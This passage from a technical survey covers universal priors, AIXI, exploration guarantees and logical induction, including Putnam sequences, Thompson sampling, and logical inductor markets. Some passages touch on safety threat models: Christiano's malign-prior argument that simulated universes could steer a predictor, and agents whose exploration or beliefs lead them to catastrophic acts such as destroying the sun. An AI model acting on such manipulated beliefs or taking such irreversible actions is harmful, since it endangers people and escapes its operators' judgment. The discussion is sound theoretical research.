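Every other deterministic agent does too, while one that tosses a coin for its first action gets 0.5 in both. The corollary therefore gives no reason to prefer a different deterministic agent, but it limits what a natural machine could achieve. *From AGI to ASI* accepts this limit and states that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every individual environment. Agreeing on a machine would fix the weights for the average, but those weights are a poor guide to what the agent will meet if someone who knows how it works designs its environment.

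### Computable approximations

Agreement on a machine would also leave a dilemma. Neth argues that the usual response to the uncomputability of Solomonoff's priors undermines the usual defence of an arbitrary machine. People usually defend an arbitrary machine by appealing to convergence. If two priors give probability zero to the same events, then as both are updated on the same data, their largest disagreement about any event almost surely shrinks to zero. All of Solomonoff's priors meet this condition once adjusted to be proper probability distributions. People usually respond to the charge of uncomputability by saying that the priors can be approximated, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time.

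Every computable prior rules out the computable sequence that always contradicts its predictions, by an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963. His procedure starts with a 0, then writes a 1 whenever the prior gives 1 a probability below one half, and a 0 otherwise, so the prior never gives the next symbol a probability above one half. For example, if the prior estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of ones so far + 1) / (number of symbols so far + 2), the procedure yields 010101... forever. A person would spot the pattern at once, but the prior's forecasts converge to one half.

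A second predictor might give the alternating sequence a prior probability of 0.5 and otherwise follow the same rule. As the alternation continues, the second predictor becomes nearly certain that the pattern will never stop, while the first still gives this a probability of zero. Neth cites a result of Nielsen and Stewart that covers such cases. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two becoming maximally opposed as they learn the same facts.

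A serious approximation to Solomonoff's prior would detect such a simple pattern, but it has its own Putnam sequence, and another approximation may have a different one. One could admit only approximations that exclude the same events, but they would then share an assumption about which computable patterns never occur, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid. Two ways of approximating the same prior can also diverge, so the choice of machine is not the only source of the problem.

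Neth considers the reply that an agent can hold the uncomputable prior and use the approximation only to calculate. He doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it can't represent or act on, though he admits that this depends on what having a prior means. His doubt seems right when behaviour is the evidence for an agent's prior. If the approximation produces every action, an observer has no more reason to attribute the uncomputable prior to the agent than any other prior that would rationalize the same actions. Neth's result shows only that approximations aren't guaranteed to agree, so well-chosen ones might still agree on nearly all the data anyone is likely to encounter.

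### Recent defences

Recent defenders of universal priors mostly accept that these priors depend on the choice of universal machine, and try to limit how much this matters. *Realism about the external world* (2026) defends a theory built on such priors by counting as predictions only those results that hold for every universal machine, which it describes as standard practice in algorithmic information theory. This rule works well for prediction, where many such results follow from the invariance theorem. For AIXI, Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem. The results that still hold for every machine are mostly about AIXI's beliefs, such as the result that it learns the value of its own policy while following it. Under this rule, the theory would therefore make few predictions about what AIXI does.

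*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines its weights through a "canonical enumeration" of Turing machines, which assumes that the choice of enumeration is already settled. *From AGI to ASI* lists the universal prior among its core assumptions, alongside a discounting scheme, and acknowledges that no discounting scheme is uniquely optimal, so someone has to choose one. The choice of reference machine is as free as the choice of discount factor.

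An ordinary machine might also produce a bad prior. Paul Christiano has argued that the universal prior is "malign". A short program can compute an entire universe, and its inhabitants might try to influence anyone elsewhere who predicts with the universal prior. They could do this by making their universe reproduce that person's observations up to a chosen moment and then depart from them. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, used to reject this argument. He explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that he thought if the universal prior gives significant weight to such a simulation, then so should we, so it isn't really an attack. He has since changed his mind somewhat. The argument remains informal, and different simulators might want to push the predictions in different directions. Nobody has proven whether their influences would offset each other,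 just as nobody has proven whether the punishments in AIXI's prior balance.

The most defensible position is that a universal prior encodes knowledge rather than pure ignorance, because the choice of machine determines which hypotheses are short. An agent that refuses to touch a lever because its prior makes hell probable is behaving sensibly if the prior is well founded, just as a robot should avoid a live cable. On this view, when AIXI obeys a dogmatic prior, the fault lies with whoever supplied the machine, not with AIXI's decision rule. But then the designer has to know enough about the agent's surroundings to choose a machine whose short programs describe them.

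## Whether evidence and exploration correct a bad prior

Unlike a sequence predictor, an agent has to take the actions that would show its prior to be wrong. A designer who doesn't know enough to choose a good prior therefore can't count on the agent's experience to make up for it. Theorists have designed agents that explore enough to correct a bad prior, but the same exploration can ruin or destroy them.

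### What the agent learns from its own actions

A Bayesian agent learns the value of the policy it follows. If $\pi$ is that policy and $\mu$ is the true environment, then with probability 1

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\to 0.$$

Even under a dogmatic prior, the agent's forecasts of what it will see can't stay wrong. This result, called on-policy convergence, holds because the mixture assigns any series of percepts at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that $\mu$ assigns it, which is much the same reason that a predictor's errors are bounded.

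The theorem covers only the percepts that result from following $\pi$, so a false belief about the results of an action the agent never takes can last forever.

Whether such a belief survives depends on what the agent thinks a test would cost. Take again the agent whose left door always gives 0.5 and which assigns probability $p$ to the right door always giving 1. If it thinks that the right door is otherwise just empty, one look is worthwhile whenever

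$$p>\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

The threshold falls from 1/11 for $\gamma=0.9$ to 1/101 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 1/1,001 for $\gamma=0.999$. A patient enough agent will therefore test any belief that a door is useless, unless it is certain of that belief. But if the agent thinks that the right door otherwise ends all reward, then trying it is worth only $p$, and the agent will try it only if $p$ exceeds 1/2, however patient it is.

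### Asymptotic optimality

To judge whether an agent eventually overcomes its prior, theorists compare it with one that knows the true environment. Let $V_\mu^*(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy has in $\mu$ after the history $h_{<t}$. The agent's shortfall at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t=V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, $\Delta_t$ goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same holds for the average of $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_t$. The weak version allows infinitely many bad mistakes as long as the fraction of steps with such mistakes goes to zero. An agent with a shortfall of 0.5 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zero at all other steps, makes a thousand such mistakes in its first million steps, but its average shortfall is only 0.0005. Leike also considers optimality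 "in mean", which requires the expected shortfall to go to zero. This also allows infinitely many bad mistakes, provided that their probability shrinks to zero.

All three versions measure how far the agent falls short of the best policy from its present situation. An agent in hell, where no policy would get any reward, therefore counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter object that an agent can satisfy the weak version by walking into traps.

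Hutter found that a Bayes-optimal agent meets even the strong standard in ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, provided that its effective horizon grows without limit. In these environments, the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and no mistake is permanent. The effective horizon is the number of steps that carry nearly all of the agent's remaining discount weight. It stays constant under geometric discounting but grows under the weights $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$. With these weights, 99 percent of the remaining weight falls on about the next 113 steps at step 100, and on about the next 9,200 at step one million.

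The proof relies on a wasteful policy that ignores everything the agent has seen, explores the environment from scratch and then acts on what it finds. In an ergodic process, the number of steps this exploration takes does not depend on when it starts. Suppose it takes 1,000 steps. With the weights above, those steps carry 39 percent of the remaining weight if the agent starts at step one million, about 5 percent at step 100 million, and 0.5 percent at step ten billion. So if it starts late enough, this policy gets close to the best possible value in every environment of the class. The Bayes-optimal policy's value, averaged over the posterior, is at least as high. Since the true environment keeps some posterior weight, the Bayes-optimal agent's shortfall there must also go to zero.

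If the horizon is bounded, the loss from 1,000 steps without reward never becomes negligible, and the threat of a long spell without reward can still keep the agent from exploring. If some mistakes are permanent, an agent that explores from scratch can lose all future reward, even with a growing horizon. Hutter's class of computable environments contains such mistakes, so the proof doesn't apply to AIXI.

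### The "good enough" effect

Although that proof fails, AIXI might still be asymptotically optimal for some other reason. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) showed that AIXI can be suboptimal, and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any static prior. Leike gives a proof that can be illustrated with two doors. In the environment $\mu$, the left door gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The right door leads into a corridor that gives no reward and eventually leads back to the doors. The corridor gets longer as time passes, so an agent that enters at step $t$ has only a fraction $1/t$ of its discount weight left when it comes out.

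1. Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent entered the corridor infinitely often. At each entry, the true value of its policy would be at most $1/t$.
2. By on-policy convergence, its own estimate of that value would approach the true value, so at late entries it would be close to zero.
3. But $\mu$ is deterministic and predicts every percept correctly, so its posterior weight never falls below $w(\mu)$. Since the agent could get 0.5 in $\mu$ by staying with the left door, the value it expects from its best policy is never below $w(\mu)/2$.
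4. These two statements contradict each other, so the agent enters the corridor only finitely many times. After its last visit it opens the left door forever.
5. Now take an environment that is identical to $\mu$ until after that last visit, but in which the right door leads to heaven from then on. The agent sees the same percepts and acts in the same way, so it gets 0.5 at every step when it could have had 1.

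For example, if $w(\mu)$ is 1/1,000, the agent's estimate can't fall below 0.0005, whereas entering the corridor at step 10,000 is worth at most 0.0001.

Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect, because the agent decides at some point that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration is not worthwhile. The proof holds for every full-support prior over Hutter's class, so agreement on a natural reference machine would not prevent the effect. Still, this is a milder criticism of AIXI than the dogmatic prior. The agent may have had good reason to give up on the right door, and it loses out only because the world changed later without any sign visible from its position, whereas under a dogmatic prior it may never try that door at all.

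### Agents built to explore

An asymptotically optimal agent can never stop exploring. Leike shows this with a path that opens at an unknown step. An agent that has found the path closed a hundred times can't tell whether it has opened since, so it has to keep checking. Each check must last for an entire effective horizon, because the reward may not come until the end of it.

These checks waste time if the path never opens. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. Lattimore also proved that if the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, because a single check then takes up a fixed share of the agent's life so far. Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but Leike later stressed that Lattimore and Hutter's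 theorem covers only deterministic policies.

Lattimore's agent, BayesExp, follows the Bayes-optimal policy most of the time but has periods in which it seeks information instead of maximizing expected reward. It is weakly asymptotically optimal under any full-support prior, provided that its horizon grows more slowly than its age, so that exploration takes up a vanishing share of its time. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions that are, by its own beliefs, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Under a dogmatic prior, it may assign a 99 percent chance that departing from the chosen policy leads to hell, and eventually depart anyway.

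A Thompson sampling agent explores by drawing an environment at random from its posterior, following the optimal policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then drawing again. Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one, whatever the agent's discount function.

The result is easiest to understand for deterministic environments. If the agent draws an environment that predicts more reward than the true one can give, it soon receives less than predicted and learns from that. An environment that predicts too little reward is harder to rule out, since its predictions may all come true while the agent follows the policy that is best in it. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent occasionally draws it, or one much like it, and gets more reward than the pessimistic environment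 allows. In environments that involve chance, bad luck can look like a refutation, so Leike needs a different, statistical proof.

Thompson sampling can help an agent overcome a dogmatic prior. In Leike's version of that prior with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the twins that punish any departure from the chosen policy keep about 99 percent of the weight as long as the agent follows it. A Thompson sampler draws an ordinary environment about once in a hundred draws, and departs if the optimal policy for that environment differs from the chosen one. Any reward it then receives refutes all the twins. If every draw lasts 44 steps and departing is optimal in every ordinary environment, the agent leaves the chosen policy after about 4,400 steps on average. With $\varepsilon=2^{-20}$, as for the always-left machine, it takes about 46 million steps.

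The prior no longer determines the agent's long-run behavior, but it still determines how long the agent takes to reach it. Asymptotic optimality puts no limit on that time. Leike notes that the usual guarantee, in which the time grows only polynomially with the required accuracy and confidence, is impossible in general environments.

A Thompson sampler also explores when it has little to gain. In an example adapted from Leike, an agent opens one of 101 doors at each step. The first door always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the other hundred always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With 100 steps left and no idea which of the hundred gives 1, a Bayes-optimal agent opens the first door every time and loses a total of 1 compared with an agent that knows the right door. A Thompson sampler never opens the first door, because it isn't the best door in any environment the sampler might draw.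 If it draws a new environment after each failure, it tries about 50 empty doors before it finds the right one, and so loses about 50.

Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, because the agent keeps making detours to check closed paths and completes each one it starts. Leike expects drawing a new environment at every step would solve this for some kinds of discounting, but considers it too inefficient to be practical.

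Another remedy is to make the agent optimistic, so that it acts on the most favourable hypothesis its evidence has not yet excluded. It then either receives the reward or can discard the hypothesis. Peter Sunehag and Hutter used this idea to build asymptotically optimal agents. A dogmatic prior has little influence on such an agent, because a favourable hypothesis with a weight of one billionth counts as much as one with a weight of one half. For the same reason, the agent ignores a well-founded warning until it has conclusive evidence.

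A knowledge-seeking agent ignores reward and takes the actions from which it expects to learn the most. According to Leike, such an agent explores enough to predict the consequences of every policy, including those it doesn't follow. Leike considers an agent that seeks knowledge up to some step and then follows the Bayes-optimal policy to collect reward. He rejects the plan because the agent would have to know the true environment to check whether it had explored for long enough.

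### Exploration that destroys the agent

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter argue that any agent with such a guarantee is in danger. In *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, one of them writes that in a "minimally difficult and dangerous" environment, exploring enough to be sure of strong performance in the limit is enough to kill the agent.

Two environments show why. In both, the left door gives 0.5 every time. Opening the right door destroys the agent in the deadly environment and leads to heaven in the generous one. Until the agent opens the right door, it sees the same things in both. If it has a 10 percent chance of never opening that door in the deadly environment, it has the same chance in the generous one, where it would then get 0.5 forever instead of 1. Such an agent is not asymptotically optimal in the generous environment in any of the three senses. An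 agent that is asymptotically optimal in both environments must therefore eventually open the right door with probability 1. In the deadly environment this destroys it, and its shortfall is zero from then on because no policy could do better after that point.

If the class contains every computable environment, warnings can't protect the agent. An engineer might tell it that the right-hand door is deadly, but the agent also has to do well in an environment where she says this and is wrong. Finding the door safe the last time doesn't protect the agent either. It has to keep retrying actions it has given up on, in case they have become worthwhile, so it will also retry one that has become deadly.

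Regret does count such losses. It is the total reward the best policy would have collected since the start, minus what the agent actually collected. In an environment with one fatal door and one that leads to heaven, an agent that picks the fatal door adds 1 to its regret at every step. Leike proves that regret grows more slowly than time for an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean, if the discounting is well behaved and the environment is recoverable. An environment is recoverable if the value an agent loses by acting as badly as possible for $t$ steps before switching to the optimal policy shrinks as $t$ grows. An environment with an avoidable deadly door is not recoverable.

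Low regret does not require asymptotic optimality in mean, let alone in the strong sense. Suppose one door always gives 1 and the other gives nothing, and an agent opens the empty one only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 20 mistakes in its first million steps, so someone who cares about total reward has little reason to object to it. But the mistakes never stop, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the agent's shortfall in discounted value is at least 0.1 at each one. The shortfall therefore does not converge to zero, and the agent is not asymptotically optimal in either sense.

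One reply to Cohen, Catt and Hutter is that the guarantee is too strong, because it requires the agent to do well in every computable environment, including those in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. People don't prepare for all of these, and a designer could settle for good performance in the plausible ones. The agent could then avoid a door that is almost certainly deadly. This is a sensible way to build an agent, but it relies on a prior, since the designer has to judge which environments are plausible.

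### A supervised learning phase

That result's co-author concludes that the agent shouldn't explore at all, and that a person or some other trusted entity should do it instead. People discussing Leike and Hutter's theorem online had already argued over a related proposal to include a phase of pure learning in AI development. An operator would override the agent's controls and force it to produce many different outputs. An agent with a dogmatic prior would then receive rewards to which its prior had given almost no probability, and it would stop believing in hell. The proposer thought that after a long enough phase, all universal priors should lead to the same result.

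A theorem in Leike's thesis gives some support to the idea that exploration can correct a bad prior. A Bayes-optimal agent may not explore enough by itself, but if another policy explores enough and the agent learns from the resulting history, it will act almost optimally. However, the theorem makes the demanding assumption that, after that history, a single policy can do almost as well as possible in every environment in the class, including the false ones.

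A critic of the proposal asked how the operator would know that the agent had explored enough. Suppose the prior gives a large weight to an environment exactly like ours, except that many good things happen if someone blows up the sun. No experiment the operator is willing to run could provide evidence against this environment. The agent would still hold this belief after the learning phase, and the belief would not affect its actions until it was able to blow up the sun.

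Whether this leads to disaster depends on the hypothesis's prior probability. Suppose leaving the sun intact is worth 0.5, and destroying it is worth 1 if the odd hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise. The agent will destroy the sun only if it gives the hypothesis a probability above 1/2. With a prior of one billionth, it will leave the sun intact even without a learning phase, but with a prior of 0.9, no amount of training that leaves the sun intact will change its decision to destroy it.

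The proposer conceded that an extremely bad prior would need an extremely long learning phase, and that some universal priors are therefore better than others, with no sharp line between good and bad ones. The critic replied that the phase would help only with "semi-good" priors, which reliably become good after a certain amount of forced exploration, and that nobody had proposed one. With a good prior, the agent would explore as much as it should without being forced.

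Another participant hoped to find a minimum rate of exploration that would work for most priors. The critic answered with an example from physics in which two theories fit everything observed so far. An experiment could decide between them, but it would destroy the universe if one of them is true. Whether to run it has to depend on how probable that theory is, which a rate fixed in advance can't take into account. A bad prior can also make an agent explore too much.

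The critic seems to be right about mistakes that nobody can undo. Forced exploration works well when mistakes do little harm. For example, a program learning to play video games can try random moves because it can start a new game after losing. But if some mistakes are fatal, the operator has to use her own prior to decide which outputs to force and which never to try. If her prior is good, the agent benefits from it, but only in the situations she thought to cover.

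### Priors that are slightly wrong

If experience can't be relied on to repair a prior, it matters how much an agent loses when its prior is only slightly wrong. Let $w$ be a good prior and $w'$ the one the agent has, both adding up to 1, and measure the distance between them by

$$d=\tfrac12\sum_\nu|w(\nu)-w'(\nu)|,$$

which is the total weight one would have to move to turn one prior into the other. Since all values lie between 0 and 1, moving this weight changes the value of any fixed policy by at most $d$. Let $\pi$ be optimal under $w$ and $\pi'$ optimal under $w'$, and let $\xi$ and $\xi'$ be the two mixtures. Then, at the start,

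$$V_\xi^{\pi'}\ \ge\ V_{\xi'}^{\pi'}-d\ \ge\ V_{\xi'}^{\pi}-d\ \ge\ V_\xi^{\pi}-2d.$$

Judged by the good prior, the agent therefore loses at most $2d$. No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose the good prior gives "left pays" a probability of 0.51 and the agent gives it just under 0.5, so the distance is just over 0.01. The agent opens the right-hand door, which is worth 0.49 under the good prior, while the left-hand door is worth 0.51. It loses 0.02, which is just under $2d$.

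This bound gives no protection against a dogmatic prior. Suppose an ordinary prior gives a millionth of its weight to environments that punish any departure from the chosen policy, and the dogmatic prior gives them 99 percent. The distance between the two priors is then about 0.99, so the bound allows a loss of 1.98. Since no loss can be greater than 1, the bound rules nothing out. The invariance theorem doesn't help, because it doesn't limit the total weight that moves between environments. It only limits the factor by which any one weight can shrink, which is enough for a predictor.

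A small distance between two priors guarantees only a small average loss, and in a particular environment the loss may be total. Suppose one agent gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 1/1,000 and another gives it one billionth, so their priors are only about 0.001 apart. Both then observe something a million times as probable under this hypothesis as under the alternatives. The first agent now gives the hypothesis odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour, and the second gives it about 1,000 to 1 against. If the hypothesis is that the left door has become deadly, the first agent will leave the door alone and the second may well open it.

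## Logical priors as probabilities for facts not yet computed

The priors discussed so far describe uncertainty about the environment. Ann doesn't know which door gives the reward, and AIXI doesn't know which program produces its percepts, but both immediately know everything that follows from each hypothesis. An agent with limited computation may know exactly which environment it is in and still not know what to do, because it hasn't had time to work out the consequences. It therefore also needs probabilities for the consequences it hasn't computed.

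### Logical omniscience

By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, that fact is a theorem of arithmetic, so it follows from any premise, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if he has not calculated it. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for this certainty about every logical consequence of what one knows.

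No limited reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski quotes an example from the philosopher Haim Gaifman. The seventeenth-century scholar Marin Mersenne believed that $2^{67}-1$ was prime, but a 1903 proof showed that it equals 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. Together with his other beliefs about multiplication, Mersenne's mistake implies that 0 = 1, but he had no quick way to find that out.

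One could apply the rule only after someone has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open how probable B should be until then. Mathematicians have sensible answers in particular cases. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that the prime number theorem makes $1/\ln N$ a reasonable first guess for the probability that a large number $N$ is prime. For $2^{67}-1$, this is about 1/46. Someone who then notices that the number is odd should double her estimate, although she has learned nothing about the outside world.

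An agent with this kind of ignorance may not know which action is best, even when its objective and environment are fully specified. Suppose Ann knows that the prize is behind the left door if the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π is 0, and behind the right door if it is 1. She still wants only more reward. She knows that the only hypothesis about the environment is true, so there is no uncertainty for an empirical prior to describe. Opening the door with the prize is worth 1 and dominates opening the other door, which is worth 0.

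But a computer that ran $10^{18}$ steps a second, and needed only one step per digit, would take $10^{82}$ seconds to find out which door that is. The universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. If Ann has to choose within the hour, she must act on some probability $p$ that the digit is 0. The left door is then worth $p$ to her and the right door $1-p$, and neither her objective nor her knowledge of the environment gives her the value of $p$.

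### Distributions over truth assignments

A truth assignment labels every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, true or false. A logical prior handles all such facts together as a probability distribution over truth assignments. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the assignments that make it true. A logically omniscient reasoner would give weight only to consistent assignments, but a limited one has to include some inconsistent ones because it hasn't found their contradictions yet.

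Suppose a reasoner starts by labelling each sentence true or false with a fair coin toss. It then proves A and "if A then B" but has not yet combined them. Of the eight ways to label A, B and "if A then B", two remain, one with B true and one with B false, so the reasoner gives B a probability of 1/2. One step of deduction rules out the assignment with B false and raises the probability to 1. More generally, such a reasoner can discard every assignment that contains a contradiction of at most $D$ symbols and increase $D$ as it gets more time. Sentences too long to appear in any of these contradictions keep a probability of 1/2.

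### Constraints that conflict

Most assignments of probabilities to sentences are unreasonable, and people have proposed several constraints to exclude them:

- **Coherence.** If A implies B, then $P(A)\le P(B)$, and for any two sentences $P(A)+P(B)=P(A\text{ or }B)+P(A\text{ and }B)$.
- **Agreement with proofs.** Sentences that the reasoner has proved get probability 1, and those it has refuted get 0.
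- **Positive probability.** A sentence that no proof refutes gets a probability above zero. This is the logical counterpart of full support.
- **Computability.** Some program produces estimates that converge to the probabilities.

Yuan credits Gaifman with the theorem that coherent probabilities that make every axiom of a theory certain are equivalent to a distribution over the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. Every such structure has the same digits of π, so full coherence again requires logical omniscience. A limited reasoner can be coherent only approximately, or in the limit as its thinking time grows without bound. Gaifman later proposed that the reasoner should assign probabilities only to a finite set of sentences and be consistent only about deductions whose steps all lie in that set. Mersenne could pass this test if some step of the factorization lay outside his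 set.

In 1964 Gaifman had proposed a further constraint, that a reasoner's probability for a true general statement, such as "no number has property F", should approach 1 as the reasoner checks more and more instances. Garrabrant and colleagues report a proof by Will Sawin and Demski that no prior can combine this condition with positive probability, computability and even a weak form of coherence.

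The twin prime conjecture, which states that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2, illustrates why. If the conjecture is false, then no such pair exists above some number N. Every instance of that statement turns out to be true, so by Gaifman's condition its probability goes to 1, and by coherence the conjecture's probability goes to 0. If the conjecture is true, correct axioms can't refute it, so its probability has to converge to something positive.

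The limiting probabilities would thus separate the true statements of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$" from the false ones. A limit is positive exactly when, from some day on, all the estimates stay above some fixed positive fraction. So a program could translate every statement of the first form into an equivalent one of the form "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$". A classical theorem of computability theory rules out such a program.

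Each proposal therefore has to give something up. Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther (2013) kept Gaifman's condition, and Sawin and Demski showed that the resulting distribution has no computable approximation. Demski kept computability. He considers applying Solomonoff's prior to a list of truth values, but it would treat them as an ordinary sequence of bits and so leave some probability on the negation of a sentence already accepted as true. His own prior generates a random theory by drawing sentences one at a time from a random grammar and discarding any that contradicts the earlier ones. A sentence's probability is the chance that it eventually appears in the theory.

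This prior is coherent. For example, a provable sentence can never contradict the sentences already on the list, so it eventually joins them and has probability 1. If logic alone settles neither A nor its negation, the outcome depends on which appears first. Suppose the grammar produces A twice as often as "not A". Leaving aside other sentences that imply one or the other, A has a probability of 2/3. A different grammar would give a different probability, so the choice of grammar matters here just as the choice of reference machine does in Solomonoff's prior.

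No program can always determine whether a list of sentences is consistent, so Demski approximates the prior by sampling. The program generates random lists and stops each one when A or "not A" appears. It searches each list for contradictions for a limited time, removes the latest sentence if it finds a contradiction, and allows more time for every new list. The share of lists that end in A converges to A's probability. Until the search is long enough to find a proof, the program handles a provable sentence like any other sentence that doesn't contradict what it has found. Demski concedes that the probability of a general statement does not approach 1 as its instances accumulate, so his prior fails Gaifman's condition.

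### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that a bookie can offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is certain to lose. But a bookie who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can do the same to the reasoner, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues base logical induction on a weaker betting standard. The bookie has limited computing power, and the reasoner may lose money to him, as long as a bookie who risks only a limited amount can't win an unlimited one.

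On each day $n$, the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence, and must buy and sell shares at that price. A share is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the reasoner's probability for the sentence. A slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day $n$, for example, it might have published all theorems with proofs of at most $n$ characters. A trader is a program that produces an order $T_n$ for each day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this standard of efficiency is not crucial to the definition.

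Let $D_n$ be the set of theorems published by day $n$. To value the trader's cash and shares, take every truth assignment $\mathbb{W}$ that makes these theorems true and handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\big(T_1+T_2+\cdots+T_n\big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ consistent with }D_n\Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

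For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day 10, the most the trader can ever be down is $4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, every share is certainly worth a dollar, and by day 110 the trader is $55 ahead. The trader's profit can keep growing like this forever, so these prices do not come from a logical inductor.

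A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the theorem is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 under every truth assignment not yet ruled out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a market that pays out only on proofs. Prices in that market would reflect provability, so a sentence and its negation could both be worth nothing. Valuing shares under truth assignments makes the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to a dollar in the long run.

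Proving that computable logical inductors exist involves a circularity, because trades depend on prices and the prices have to be safe against the trades. The definition therefore requires a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. If a trader would buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, it does neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues combine the efficient traders into one, which takes more of them into account every day, and set each day's prices so that the combined trader has nothing to gain.

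### What holds only in the limit

The price of every sentence converges. If some price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one and make at least 20 cents each time. Similar traders force the limiting prices to be coherent, so the limiting price is 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner can converge to the truth about theorems just by giving every sentence a probability of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof appears. Their stronger result is that if a program can quickly write down a list of theorems $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$, the probability that a logical inductor gives $\phi_n$ on day $n$ approaches 1, even if the proofs are extremely long. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. Checking input $n$ might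 take until day $2^n$, yet from some day on, the inductor is nearly certain by day $n$ that the output for input $n$ will be one of the three. The inductor's probabilities are prices for shares that pay a dollar if a sentence is true, so if it weren't nearly certain, a trader could repeatedly buy underpriced shares, wait for the program to finish and collect the dollar.

This guarantee concerns sentences whose proofs are still far off, but it too is asymptotic. Nobody can say in advance by which day the inductor's prices will reflect a given pattern, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their bounds on the speed of convergence as poor. The criterion does not constrain the prices on any finite number of days.

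Positive probability is also guaranteed only in the limit. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1, at a distance from both that depends on the sentence's complexity. On any given day, however, the algorithm in the paper prices all but finitely many sentences at 0. An inductor can later raise a price from 0, whereas a Bayesian could never raise a probability from 0. If the axioms leave a sequence of bits completely open, the inductor's limiting prices give every possible beginning of the sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it.

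Logical inductors can't meet Gaifman's condition because they are computable, coherent in the limit and give positive probability to unrefuted sentences. The algorithm is also far too inefficient to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it theoretically interesting but impractical.

### A far digit of π

If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they look, a logical inductor eventually treats far digits like rolls of a fair ten-sided die. Suppose that on each day $n$ it has to price the sentence "digit $2^n$ of π is a 7". The sentence is easy to write, but no known method would let a trader compute the digit in time. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could repeatedly sell a share and wait until the digit was known. It would collect 30 cents per share and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents. No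 one has proved that all ten digits are equally frequent in π, so the 10 percent depends on an assumption about π as well as on the logical induction criterion.

The price of one particular digit changes differently. Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* considers how a close relative of the logical inductor would price the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, the digit on which Ann's choice depends. On day 10, the probability that the digit is 0 will be around 50 percent at best, because a trader allowed $n^2$ steps on day $n$ has only 100 steps, too few to compute the digit. By day $10^{100}$, the trader has $10^{200}$ steps, which is enough, and the probability is close to 0 or 1.

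The traders have done the computation and their trades have moved the prices, although nobody has given the reasoner an observation or a new axiom in the meantime. Benson-Tilsen finds this troubling because the learning is hidden. Once a computation has returned 0, one can't get a reasonable answer about what the reasoner would have believed if the computation had returned 1. This is an obstacle to building an "updateless" agent, which keeps choosing its policy from its original prior.

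### Evidence from computation

Evidence for an empirical prior consists of observations. Ann can't work out how a coin landed in another room just by thinking, but she can work out a digit of π that way.

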